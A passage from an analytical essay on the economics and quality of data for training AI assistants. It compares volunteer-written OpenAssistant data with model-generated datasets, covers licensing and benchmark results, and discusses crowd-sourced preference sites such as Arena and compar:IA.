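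Lambert puts the 2026 price of a single human preference judgement at about \$1 or more, and sometimes over \$10 per prompt, compared with less than \$0.01 for a judgement from a leading model. At those prices, judging OpenAssistant's 17,966 pairs would cost between about \$18,000 and \$180,000 with humans, and less than \$180 with a model. Judging UltraFeedback's 340,025 pairs would cost at least \$340,000 with humans, and less than \$3,400 with a model. Leading models cost more to use in 2023, so these figures describe the current price gap better than the choice OpenAssistant's organisers faced.

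OpenAssistant never paid the \$470,000, because its writers were unpaid volunteers, who gave an average of about 2.3 hours each on the three-minute assumption. But the project still needed a website, moderators and people to fix bugs. A few weeks of that would almost certainly have cost more than \$65, so using a model could cost less than using even unpaid writers.

Volunteers would also have struggled to keep up as datasets grew. Lambert estimates that Alpaca contains about 10 million training tokens, the Tülu 3 dataset about 500 million and OpenThoughts 3, made for reasoning models, about 10 billion. At 221 tokens each, OpenAssistant's 69,614 assistant messages come to about 15 million. Matching Tülu 3 would have taken volunteers more than 30 times the work of OpenAssistant's first release, or around a million hours. Generating 500 million tokens at OpenAI's March 2023 price would have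 cost about \$1,000.

None of this tells a developer whether the cheap replies were good enough to train on, which depends on how the resulting models perform.

### What the licences allowed

A company could not spend \$42 and use the results in a product. Taori and colleagues barred all commercial use of Alpaca and gave three reasons. Meta's licence for LLaMA, the base model, was non-commercial. OpenAI's terms of use prohibited customers from developing competing models, and Alpaca's instruction data came from an OpenAI model. The team also hadn't built adequate safety measures.

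Vicuna had similar restrictions. LMSYS offered its demo for non-commercial use only, subject to LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms and ShareGPT's privacy practices. It released the training code and model weights but had no plan to release the conversations, so other developers could copy the method but not use the same data.

OpenAssistant released its data under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. A company could use it to train a permissively licensed base model, such as Pythia or Falcon, and sell the resulting assistant without breaching OpenAI's terms of use. This was a practical reason to have people write the replies, even though a model could produce them more cheaply.

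Open data doesn't remove restrictions on the base model, though. When OpenAssistant built a model on the original LLaMA, LAION could release only files that users had to combine with Meta's weights. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 under terms that allowed most commercial use, so models based on it didn't need this workaround. After that, OpenAI's terms remained an argument against using distilled data, but LLaMA's licence was no longer much of one.

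Those terms probably mattered most to companies with products to sell and lawyers to consult. A student training a model for a thesis had little to fear from them. The terms are part of an agreement between OpenAI and its customers, and it's less clear that they bind someone who only downloads a dataset that a customer has published. Cui and colleagues released UltraFeedback to the open-source community although GPT-4 had judged every reply in it. Lambert says it is common for developers of open models to take training data from closed commercial ones. The restriction preserved some demand for human writing, but it didn't stop distilled data from spreading.

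Volunteer data also offered less legal certainty than its defenders suggested. The GitHub post that supported the closure called OpenAssistant's data the most ethical dataset in existence, because people had submitted all of it with full consent. But some volunteers had pasted in ChatGPT's answers, and the organisers couldn't be sure of catching every case, so a cautious company would still have had to check the data itself.

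### Did free assistants remove the reason to help?

Chatbots could also have harmed OpenAssistant by giving volunteers what they had wanted from it. Stack Overflow is the best-known example of a volunteer site that lost activity this way. *From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026) cites research that found posts there fell 25% within months of ChatGPT's release, and another study that found the remaining questions became harder, presumably because people took the easy ones to a chatbot.

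Programmers with broken code used to post a question on Stack Overflow and wait for a stranger to answer. ChatGPT answers in seconds, so they don't post, and the people who enjoy answering questions have fewer of them.

By contrast, few of OpenAssistant's volunteers can have written prompts because they urgently needed a stranger's answer. ChatGPT was also free before the project began, and the project existed because people were dissatisfied with ChatGPT's closed data. The availability of a free ChatGPT therefore can't by itself explain why people joined in large numbers in February 2023 and lost interest later that year.

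The arrival of open assistants is a more likely cause. From April, anyone could use OpenAssistant's own chat, and in July Meta released versions of Llama 2 already trained for conversation. Kilcher said in the podcast interview that Meta was becoming the most open company in the field, and that developers would find Llama 2 good enough for many applications. Volunteers who had joined because there was no open alternative to ChatGPT could now download one, so even those who still believed in the project's aims may have found them less urgent.

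There is no direct evidence that anyone left OpenAssistant because other open assistants drew them away. The slowdown in development doesn't settle the question, because new items had already fallen to two or three a day within a week of Llama 2's release, which suggests the decline began earlier. The timestamps in the project's two datasets could provide a better test. If open assistants drew people away, contributions should have fallen more sharply after April and again after July than after earlier bursts of publicity. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

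An effect as large as Stack Overflow's 25% drop in posts would also leave most of OpenAssistant's decline unexplained. A drop of that size would hurt a volunteer project but wouldn't normally close it. OpenAssistant's tracker slowed by more than 90%, although posts and software tickets are different measures.

Fono and colleagues propose that chatbots and forums could help each other. An AI company would send a forum questions that are difficult for its model, and the forum would publish the ones that suited its community. They simulated this with real questions from the Stack Exchange network of forums. They measured a question's value to the model by how poorly the model predicted its text, and its value to the forum by how many views it received. These two values often diverged. In the simulations, the company still obtained 51% to 63% of the value estimated for an ideal arrangement with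 full information, and the forum obtained 58% to 70%.

The divergence also matters for volunteer assistant data. As chatbots improve, the questions that most need human answers become more specialised, and a general crowd may find them less interesting and be less able to answer them. A project that sent volunteers only the questions models couldn't answer would also lose the variety that many OpenAssistant volunteers liked.

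### Which explanation has the best support

The strongest evidence is for a shortage of people to run the project. A member of the team stated it directly, Kilcher's other work is publicly documented, and the GitHub numbers show that development had slowed months earlier. The organisers also cited the burden of infrastructure and moderation, although the size of the bill is unknown. Kilcher's remark that interest had waned is first-hand too, but the organisers gave no figures for how many people stopped writing replies.

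We can only infer the effects of cheap data and free assistants from prices and dates. The organisers didn't mention these effects, but that is only weak evidence against them, because people who have spent a year on an unpaid project would naturally rather call it completed than overtaken. Their actions are more informative. When they closed the project, they published a second dataset of human conversations, which suggests they still thought the material useful. Earlier, Kilcher and colleagues had planned to have people rank replies from OpenAssistant's own models, and Alpaca's cheap demonstrations couldn't replace those rankings.

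Distilled data may have mattered most to the people who could have rescued the project. Programmers deciding whether to take over the servers, and companies deciding whether to keep donating computing power, could see that a few hundred dollars now bought a dataset of similar size. The team's own account implies that OpenAssistant could have continued for a while if someone had offered in October 2023 to pay for hosting and a full-time coordinator. On price alone, that person would have done better to pay for model-generated data, unless they needed data they could use in a commercial product.

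## How models trained on volunteer data compare with the alternatives

Model-written replies cost thousands of times less than human-written ones in 2023, but the saving is only worthwhile if models trained on them perform about as well. Researchers tested this by training the same base model on different datasets. Models trained on OpenAssistant's data were much better at conversation than models trained on Alpaca's, but somewhat worse than models trained on the best model-written data. Training on OpenAssistant's data improved knowledge and mathematics very little.

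Since those comparisons were made in 2023, models have become better than most people at writing replies, though Lambert makes an exception for some of the hardest reasoning problems. The results are therefore a poor guide to what a developer should use today, but they remain a fair measure of the quality of the volunteers' work at the time.

### OpenAssistant's own tests

Kilcher and colleagues fine-tuned base models from three families, Pythia, Falcon and LLaMA, and compared the fine-tuned models with ChatGPT and with untuned models. In the table, "standard tests" is the average score on seven question sets, mostly on everyday reasoning, science and reading. The chat rating is an Elo rating, as used in chess, based on other language models' judgements of the replies. OpenAI Evals is a mixed collection of tests, and the coding test asks for short programs.

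| Model | Standard tests | Chat rating | OpenAI Evals | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | – | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Pythia 12B, untuned | 60.33 | – | – | – |
| Pythia 12B, OpenAssistant | 60.28 | 997 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Falcon 40B, untuned | 72.29 | – | – | – |
| Falcon 40B, top-ranked OpenAssistant conversations | 74.04 | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon 40B, OpenAssistant and other data | 74.40 | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
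| LLaMA 65B, untuned | 67.24 | – | – | – |
| LLaMA 30B, OpenAssistant | 68.03 | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA 30B, OpenAssistant with RLHF | 68.51 | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

Training on the volunteers' data raised Falcon's average score on the standard tests by 1.75 points but lowered Pythia's by 0.05, although the paper describes the improvements as consistent. The tuned LLaMA scored slightly higher than an untuned LLaMA twice its size. Small gains are about what one would expect, because these tests mostly measure what a model learned in pretraining, and a few tens of thousands of conversations can't add much to that.

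The comparison with ChatGPT depends on the test. Falcon's chat rating of 1192 implies it would beat ChatGPT in about 62% of contests, but it scored only 0.09 on coding, against ChatGPT's 0.72. A second Falcon model was trained on about 88,000 examples, a third of them from OpenAssistant. The rest included programming exercises, school mathematics and ChatGPT conversations of the kind used for Vicuna, so the team was already combining distilled data with its own. This mixture improved every score except the chat rating.

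Reinforcement learning also had mixed results. It raised LLaMA's chat rating by 89 points and its score on standard tests by half a point, but lowered its coding score from 0.20 to 0.15. Many users felt the models trained this way followed instructions more closely. Still, Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't get the large, uniform improvements OpenAI reported for InstructGPT.

### Rankings of the wrong replies

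OpenAssistant's reward models were trained on volunteers' rankings of replies written by other volunteers rather than by a model, because the site was already collecting those rankings for quality control. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this at least partly explains their weaker results.

The difference matters because people and models make different mistakes. Suppose somebody asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One volunteer writes two careful paragraphs, and another writes half a line with a spelling mistake. Rankers prefer the first, and from thousands of similar pairs the reward model learns to give higher scores for effort, completeness and correct spelling. But the language model writes two fluent paragraphs every time, and two of its replies may differ only in that one recommends a treatment that sets the stain. The reward model was trained on few pairs like this,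 so its scores for them are not much better than guesses. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards whatever those scores happen to favour.

Preference data is on-policy if it comes from replies by the model in training or a close relative. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that each model has its own patterns of writing, so judgements of a close relative's replies are more dependable for training. Demonstrations don't need to be on-policy, because developers train a base model on them directly, without contrasting a better reply with a worse one. OpenAssistant's demonstrations were therefore no worse for being written by people, but its rankings of human-written replies were probably less dependable for training.

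Meta designed its collection process around this problem. *Llama 2* (2023) describes collecting human judgements in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, Meta gathered judgements of replies from the latest versions of the model, because a reward model can quickly become less accurate once the language model's output changes. Meta trained five successive RLHF versions. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it repeated the cycle for its next generation of models, and annotators sometimes also edited the better reply, which gave three ranked replies instead of two.

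Later experiments partly support Kilcher and colleagues' suspicion. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the source of their preference data. One was trained on the model's own replies (on-policy data), the other on replies from a pool of different models. The same reward model chose the better reply in both cases. On-policy data gave win rates 5.7 percentage points higher in mathematics and 7.0 points higher in coding, but 2.9 points lower in creative writing and 3.3 points lower in personal recommendations. Overall, the two sources were almost equal, and an even mixture of both beat either one.

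*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) reports that other models' replies help more early in preference training and a model's own replies help more later. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a lightly trained model learned more from a much stronger model's replies than from its own, but models with thorough instruction training did not. *CroCo* (2026) found that a multilingual model often gained nothing from another model's replies, and at most 1.7 points, while its own replies helped in 10 of 14 settings.

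OpenAssistant's models were lightly trained by later standards, so rankings of human-written replies may have helped them. But in these experiments, the replies that the trained model hadn't written came from other models rather than people. Nobody seems to have compared a model trained on volunteers' rankings of human replies with one trained on the same volunteers' rankings of its own replies.

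A shortage of data could also explain the weak results. OpenAssistant's first dataset yielded about 18,000 pairs for training a reward model, while Meta found that its own reward models were still improving with more than a million pairs. Meta also kept older public preference datasets in its training mixture because it saw no harm from them, even though their replies came from other systems.

In one of Meta's tests, an OpenAssistant reward model picked the reply that Meta's annotators had judged more helpful 53.8% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Meta's own reward model did so 63.2% of the time. The test doesn't settle whether training data caused the gap, because the two had different base models and *Llama 2* doesn't state what data the OpenAssistant model was trained on.

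### The same base model with different data

A comparison with an untuned model can't show whether some other dataset would have worked better. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each of twelve public datasets and on two mixtures. The table gives some of their results. For the chat test, GPT-4 compared each model's replies to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that generated Alpaca's data.

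| Training data | Source of the replies | Examples | Knowledge | Maths | Coding | Chat wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 28.6 | – |
| OpenAssistant | volunteers | 34,795 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 31.9 | 58.1% |
| Dolly | Databricks employees | 15,011 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 31.0 | 13.7% |
| CoT | academic datasets, with reasoning written by people | 100,000 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 23.7 | 6.0% |
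| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 52,002 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 29.9 | 21.9% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 52,002 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 36.6 | 63.1% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT and other models | 168,864 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 70.5% |
| Human mixture | people and academic datasets | about 250,000 | 50.2 | 38.5 | 25.0 | 35.0% |
| Human and GPT mixture | both | about 491,000 | 49.3 | 40.5 | 35.9 | 56.5% |

Among the twelve individual datasets, OpenAssistant's had the third-highest average across the paper's six tests, behind ShareGPT and GPT4-Alpaca. Without the chat test, it ranked sixth, and its average of 32.6 was slightly below the untuned model's 33.6.

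Most of that loss came from a test of question answering in eleven languages, where OpenAssistant's data lowered the score from 43.2 to 33.4 even though the dataset covers 35 languages. The test measures how closely a reply matches a short reference answer, so a model trained to answer in paragraphs may lose points for the extra words. ShareGPT and GPT4-Alpaca, which also have long replies, caused even larger drops.

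Training on the CoT examples, in which people had written out their reasoning step by step, raised the maths score more than training on any of the distilled datasets. This suggests that OpenAssistant's weakness in maths wasn't due to human authorship. Its volunteers answered whatever other volunteers had asked, and presumably few of those questions needed long written working.

Training on the volunteers' replies made the model's output much less toxic. When Wang and colleagues tested the untuned model with prompts designed to draw out hate speech, 82.6% of its output was toxic. Training on OpenAssistant's data reduced this to 5.2%, compared with 78.9% for Dolly, 58.1% for Alpaca and 1.2% for GPT4-Alpaca. The model trained on OpenAssistant's data also gave truthful and informative answers to 48.6% of questions about common misconceptions, up from 23.6% for the untuned model.

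Wang and colleagues conclude that human-written datasets are "lacking in comparison" with distilled ones. They base this on ratings by 18 researchers and students, who judged replies from a model trained on a mixture of human-written datasets. OpenAssistant supplied only about 14% of that mixture, and most of the rest came from academic collections that lead models to give very short answers. A model trained only on OpenAssistant's data won far more chat comparisons than the one trained on the mixture.

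Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) got even better results from the volunteers' data using QLoRA, a method for fine-tuning large models with much less memory. They kept only the top-ranked reply at each step of a conversation, which left 9,209 examples, and named the resulting models Guanaco. GPT-4 then scored replies to 80 questions, and the table gives each model's total as a percentage of ChatGPT's. All of these models started from LLaMA 65B.

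| Training data | Size of the dataset | Knowledge | Chat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.4 | – |
| OpenAssistant (Guanaco) | 9,209 | 62.2 | 99.3% |
| Alpaca | 51,942 | 62.5 | 70.7% |
| FLAN v2 | over 15 million | 63.9 | 48.4% |

Models trained on the best of the volunteers' replies did much better in conversation than models trained on a distilled dataset more than five times as large. The replies did not improve results on the multiple-choice test of knowledge, where Guanaco, which was trained on them, scored slightly below the untuned model. Among models with 13 billion parameters, Vicuna, which was trained on distilled conversations, still had a small lead over Guanaco, 94.9% to 90.4%, though the margins of error were about five points.

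Using the volunteers' rankings simply to choose the best replies seems to have worked at least as well as using them to build a reward model. The 33-billion-parameter version of Guanaco, which was trained without reinforcement learning, scored 97.8%, while OpenAssistant's RLHF model of the same size scored 94.9%. That gap is also within the margin of error.

### When GPT-4 is the judge

Most of the favorable evidence for OpenAssistant's data comes from chat tests judged by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between a model's win rate in these tests and the average number of different tokens in its replies. Longer replies are often more useful, so GPT-4 may not have been judging by length alone, but a model that only learned to write more would probably have ranked higher too. OpenAssistant's replies averaged more than three times the length of Alpaca's, and ShareGPT's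 more than five times.

GPT-4 also favors its own answers. In Dettmers and colleagues' tournament, its rating was 1348 when GPT-4 was the judge and 1176 when crowd workers judged the same contests. This makes GPT4-Alpaca's five-point lead over OpenAssistant in the chat test hard to interpret, because GPT-4 was judging a model that had learned to write like GPT-4. OpenAssistant also had an advantage, because 188 of the 805 test instructions came from its evaluation set and probably resembled its training prompts.

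GPT-4 tended to give a higher score to whichever reply came first, so the 65-billion-parameter Alpaca model scored 77.9% when its reply was placed before ChatGPT's and 63.0% when it was placed second. Dettmers and colleagues averaged the two orders, which deals with this bias but not the others.

Human ratings are inconclusive. The crowd workers rated the biggest Guanaco model above ChatGPT, by a margin implying it would win 65% of their matchups. They also ranked the smallest Guanaco third of eight systems, while GPT-4 ranked it last. Human raters agreed with each other only moderately, and Dettmers and colleagues disagreed among themselves about many of the replies. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 gave a small model trained partly on distilled data a higher win rate than a much bigger one trained on the human mixture, but human raters found the bigger model's replies acceptable more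 often.

A chat score is reasonable evidence that people will like a model's manner, but a test with known answers is a much better measure of correctness. When Dettmers and colleagues asked Guanaco to factorise 1833, it confidently called the number prime. The correct factorisation is 3 × 13 × 47, and the correction given in the paper is also wrong. A judge that doesn't do the arithmetic could easily give Guanaco's answer full marks.

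### Languages in which generated text was weak

Training data generated by a stronger model works only if that model writes well in the language concerned. In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model in 101 languages on templated data, machine-translated data and 199,500 of the Aya volunteers' examples. Over half of those examples were in languages with few digital resources, compared with 14% of the examples in the largest data source.

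The researchers tried three mixtures of training data. The one with a quarter of its examples from volunteers generally did worst, which the researchers attribute to repetition rather than quality. Training used 25 million examples in total, so the model saw each volunteer example about 31 times and may have started to memorise them. The difference wasn't large, though. On tasks absent from the training data, this version scored 73.9%, the same as the released version, and it was clearly worse only at translation into English. Volunteers' data made up 10% of the released version's training examples, so that model still saw each volunteer example about a dozen times.

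When Üstün and colleagues added the data sources one at a time, the volunteers' data improved the model's replies to open-ended requests, again as judged by GPT-4. They thought the model's worst faults probably came from the translated data. Professional annotators complained of odd word choices and bad grammar, especially in Russian and Serbian, and translation programs tend to repeat the same errors throughout a language. Text written by fluent speakers shouldn't have these errors, which is the best argument for asking volunteers to write it.

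The paper also compares the Aya model with Bactrian-X, which was trained on 3.4 million machine-translated examples. With GPT-4 as the judge, the Aya model won an average of 82% of contests in Chinese, Turkish, Telugu and Arabic, but Bactrian-X won 60% in English. The two had different base models, and 70% of the released Aya model's training was also on translated text, so the volunteers' data can't explain the whole gap.

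These results are from 2024 and come from a base model that was already old then. Models have improved since, so there are probably fewer languages now in which a fluent volunteer can write better than they do.

### How much data is enough?

OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote more than twice as many assistant messages as the 27,540 demonstrations at which Meta stopped collecting for Llama 2's supervised fine-tuning. Meta paid its annotators and could control quality more closely, but it found that data from different vendors produced markedly different models.

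Meta got better results when it replaced millions of examples from public datasets with a much smaller number of its own. Earlier results with LIMA, a small, carefully chosen dataset, had also suggested that fewer examples could be enough. Meta's researchers then compared 180 human-written replies with replies from their fine-tuned model and found that the model's were often just as good, so they decided to spend more of their annotation budget on judging replies instead of writing them.

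Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, almost 80 times as many as OpenAssistant's dataset yielded. Judging each of those pairs just once would have required volunteers to complete more than twice as many tasks as they did for OpenAssistant's entire first release.

The judgements also have to arrive at the right time, because each new version of a model needs fresh comparisons of its own replies. Lambert describes data going stale because a team wasn't ready to use it. A company can book annotators for six weeks, but OpenAssistant's volunteers came in waves after popular videos. To collect their comparisons, the project would have needed a working model online whenever a wave arrived, generating two replies for every judgement.

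A small set of demonstrations can be enough to teach a model style because the examples are all written in much the same way. Whether the question is about chess or laundry, the answer is direct, uses clear paragraphs, and ends when it is complete. After a few thousand examples the model has learned this pattern, and the facts come from pretraining.

Hard skills such as maths don't repeat from one example to the next in this way. A worked example about compound interest teaches a model little about geometry, and a model that makes one mistake in a twenty-step solution gets the wrong answer however well it writes. Developers therefore need many different problems with correct working. OpenAssistant's data raised LLaMA's maths score by half a point, while the worked examples in the CoT dataset raised it by more than 25.

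Adding more examples from an unsuitable dataset doesn't help much either. Dettmers and colleagues trained models on 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000 examples from three datasets. Tripling the number of examples raised average accuracy on the knowledge test from 39.3% to 40.0%. Switching from the worst dataset to the best raised it by almost ten points.

Recent training sets are much bigger because developers now want the hard skills as well. Tülu 3 and OpenThoughts 3 each have more than a million examples. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a set of 1.25 million prompts with reference answers for reinforcement learning, built without human annotators.

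### What people are still needed for

As of 2026, models write most demonstrations, and developers usually filter out the bad ones. There is less agreement on whether people or models should supply preference data. Academic studies find that training on models' judgements works about as well as training on people's, but Lambert reports that leading companies still regard human preference data as a major competitive advantage. As a rule of thumb, he considers human judgements noisier but less biased than models' judgements, whose biases developers sometimes discover only later. Some studies get the best results by sending difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model.

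People also write prompts, which determine which subjects the training covers, and create tasks at the limit of what models can do. They are still needed to write benchmarks and establish the correct answers. Most of this work goes to paid professionals, and little of the resulting data is public. In 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose developers had released all their human preference data along with their collection methods.

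Unpaid generalists are poorly suited to expert work. They usually can't write a chemistry problem that a leading model gets wrong, or tell which of two long proofs contains the error. A volunteer project may attract a few chemists and mathematicians, but it can't count on them. There is also little point in asking volunteers to write ordinary demonstrations in English or Spanish. But fluent speakers of a language that models handle badly can still supply both demonstrations and test questions.

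Judging everyday replies is a more promising task for volunteers. People find it far easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, and deciding which birthday message sounds warmer takes no specialist knowledge. As models improve, however, the differences between replies get smaller. Meta's best reward model agreed with annotators 80.7% of the time when they considered one reply significantly better, but only 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. A project would need many votes from a broad range of people on each close pair to learn much from it.

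Prompts are probably the kind of training data volunteers are best suited to contribute. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote far more prompts than they could answer, and in 2023 the surplus was of little use because people had to write the replies. A developer could now have a model answer all of them. Companies with popular chatbots already receive more prompts than they can use, so volunteers' prompts would matter mainly to open projects without users of their own.

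## Unpaid collections that lasted longer or asked less of people

People who use a chatbot for their own purposes produce prompts as they go, and many will say which of two replies they prefer. Several projects since 2023 have collected assistant data this way. On Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor types a question, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA. WildChat offered free access to ChatGPT and published the conversations of people who agreed. For Rushes, Microsoft researchers recorded the choices Xbox users made in story games.

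Mozilla's Common Voice, which began in 2017, relies on unpaid contributions, as OpenAssistant did, but it has lasted many times longer. Its volunteers read sentences aloud or check other people's recordings, and developers use the recordings to train speech recognition rather than assistants.

| Project | What contributors get | Effort per contribution | Who pays to run it | Data | Who may use it |
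|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Points, and a part in building an open assistant | Seconds for a label, up to half an hour for a hard reply | Donors of computing power; volunteers ran it | Prompts, demonstrations, rankings | Anyone, including companies |
| Arena | Free use of leading models | A question they wanted to ask, then a click | Grants and donations at first, now investors and customers | Prompts, paired replies, votes | Model companies see much of it; the public gets a fraction |
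| WildChat | Free use of ChatGPT | An ordinary chat | The researchers | Prompts and ChatGPT's replies | Anyone, subject to doubts about OpenAI's terms |
| compar:IA | Free use of about 100 models | A question, then a click | The French state | Prompts, paired replies, votes, mostly in French | Anyone, but many replies are off limits for training |
| Rushes | Free games | One click among four options | Microsoft | Choices about stories | Researchers, under a licence that bars malicious use |
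| Common Voice | Nothing immediate | Reading or checking one sentence | Mozilla and its funders | Speech recordings | Anyone |

### Two questions and a click

LMSYS, the group that made Vicuna, launched Chatbot Arena in spring 2023, within weeks of OpenAssistant's first release. LMSYS (2023) counted around 53,000 votes from 19,000 internet addresses in the Arena's first three months, or 2.8 votes per address. An address isn't quite a person, but the difference from OpenAssistant is still large, since the average volunteer there completed about 46 tasks. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports over 300,000 visitors, 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026, or about two prompts and less than one vote per visitor.

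These sites need far less from each person, though they have not found a way to make people stay. A visitor who votes once and never returns has still supplied a complete comparison, without reading any guidelines, and has had a question answered. compar:IA averaged about 37,500 prompts a month over 16 months, while OpenAssistant collected 40,000 messages a month for four months. The compar:IA total represents much less work, because an OpenAssistant message could be a long, researched reply.

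compar:IA gives people no pay, rankings or badges, and they don't need an account. Points are clearly not necessary for collecting votes on this scale. Whether they would have brought in more is unknown, because nobody has tried them there.

Collecting data from people's own use also avoids two of OpenAssistant's difficulties. OpenAssistant's prompters often had to invent a question or guess what a stranger would ask next, while a compar:IA user usually knows what the question was for and whether the reply helped. And because models are meant to write the answers, nobody has to check for ones pasted from ChatGPT.

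But people behave differently on a comparison site. Termignon and colleagues warn that some visitors write short, simple prompts to test the models. Others leave out work documents and medical details because the site may publish what they type. Some people probably vote without reading both replies, and a reply that is longer, more confident or has more emojis may win on style alone. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines formatting and length in these votes. It could use 137,293 clear French-language votes for one model over another, from a release with 641,277 conversation turns. That is about one vote for every five turns, and more than seven times the number of preference pairs in OpenAssistant's first dataset.

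From April 2023, WildChat's researchers ran a free chatbot on OpenAI's models, asked users for consent, and eventually published about a million conversations. Users didn't vote on the replies, so the dataset is a broad record of what people ask but contains no preference data. The replies all came from ChatGPT, so a developer who trains on them is using distilled data, which raises doubts about whether OpenAI's terms allow it. The researchers also had to pay for every reply, so the project became more expensive as people used it more.

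Of these collections, *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026) resembles annotation work least. It recruited players through the Xbox Insiders Program, whose members try out unreleased products. GPT-4o had written six branching stories in advance, and at each turning point the player chose what should happen next, usually from four options. Players saw a consent page explaining that researchers might publish their anonymised choices. In total, 8,167 unpaid players made 44,226 choices.

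That is 5.4 choices per player. Xu and colleagues give 5.4 as the average for a single playthrough, and infer that many people continued past a story's first episode, which ends after four choices. But players tried 1.4 games on average, so the totals work out to about 3.9 choices per game. Only 195 people played all six games. Most players seem to have stopped after roughly one episode, even though the game was designed to be fun.

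Each choice among four options can become three preference pairs, one for each rejected option, so the dataset could yield over 130,000 pairs. But these pairs record preferences about stories, such as fighting the guards rather than negotiating, which don't show what makes an explanation of a tax form clear. The data is better suited to studying how tastes differ. Always guessing the most popular option predicted 36.4% of choices, compared with about 25% for random guessing. GPT-5 did slightly worse than this popularity rule, even when given the player's earlier choices.

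### From student project to company

In mid-2025, about two years after the launch, LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported over 3 million votes. By June 2026, the site had over 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors, according to Angelopoulos's *\$100M in eight months*. If the two vote totals count the same thing, about 96% of the votes were cast in the year or so between them.

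By then, Arena had changed from a research project into a company. It began at the University of California, Berkeley, and ran on grants and donations, according to *LMArena lands \$1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*. Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, then postdoctoral researchers, and the professor Ion Stoica incorporated it in April 2025, and The Next Web (2026) put its total funding at \$250 million by the following June. In October it raised another \$200 million at a valuation of \$3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a \$200 Million Series B* (2026).

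So grants and donations were enough to keep the site open for two years, but most of its growth came after it had investors. Better models and wider public interest in AI must also have contributed.

Angelopoulos also reported that Arena's annual revenue had passed \$100 million, eight months after it began selling to businesses. That is \$1.22 for every vote the site had ever received, close to the \$1 or more that Lambert gives as the price of a paid human judgement. The comparison is loose because customers buy evaluations rather than individual votes, but it suggests that the votes are worth about as much to somebody as professional annotation. Voters get free use of models, which may well be a fair return for a few seconds' work, but they don't share in the revenue.

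Most visitors use Arena for free without voting. The site has recorded about one vote for every nine conversations, though some of those conversations may have taken place in parts of the site without a voting prompt.

### Who gets Arena's data

LMSYS released 33,000 conversations with votes in July 2023, well over half of what it had collected. The published share has shrunk since. Arena later published a set of 100,000, and LMArena (2025) announced another 140,000, collected between April and July 2025. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists this last set under a licence that allows commercial use with attribution. Together these releases equal about a third of 1% of the votes Arena had counted by June 2026. That figure excludes a few smaller sets, which would raise it slightly, and a file of 1.9 million results without the prompts.

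The stated policy has also changed. In its older *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised that from 1 July 2025 it would share all the votes behind its public leaderboard, with the models' names, but only some of the prompts and replies. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, omits that promise and refers to releasing "a fraction" of the data. In 2026 Arena also published the full history of its leaderboards, which is useful for studying rankings but can't be used to train a model.

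Companies whose models appear on the site get much more data. Arena sends each visitor's question to two models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can collect every prompt sent to it, but Arena keeps the votes. Developers whose open models run on someone else's servers don't receive prompts or votes directly, and in 2025 they could request only 20% of the data involving their models.

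*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how unequal the distribution of Arena's data had become. Shivalika Singh had also led the Aya dataset paper. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, so they had a stake in the results. From records of 2 million contests, they estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 models with downloadable weights but not fully open code and data received 29.7% between them, and 41 fully open models received 8.9%.

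Three practices produced the gap:

- Arena showed some companies' models far more often. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for one from the smaller company Reka.
- Companies could test unreleased models privately, and each test brought in more prompts. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4.
- Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, and open models were more likely to disappear.

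Singh and colleagues tested the value of the data by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of contests against a small Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. With 30% Arena data it won 42.7%, and with 70% it won 49.9%. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Training on Arena's data therefore made the model much better at the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask, but did not improve its general knowledge.

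Arena disputed much of the paper. It objected that the experiment didn't show a gain on Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model. That's correct, but the experiment does show that the data is useful for training, which is what matters to a developer who can't get it. Arena also accused the critics of leaving out models such as Llama, and put open models' share of contests at 40.9%. The published paper's two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the share.

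LMArena replied that any company could submit as many models for private testing as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere. It said it shows the best models more often because this gives visitors a better experience. It also called it "a positive thing" when testing and data help companies suit millions of people's preferences.

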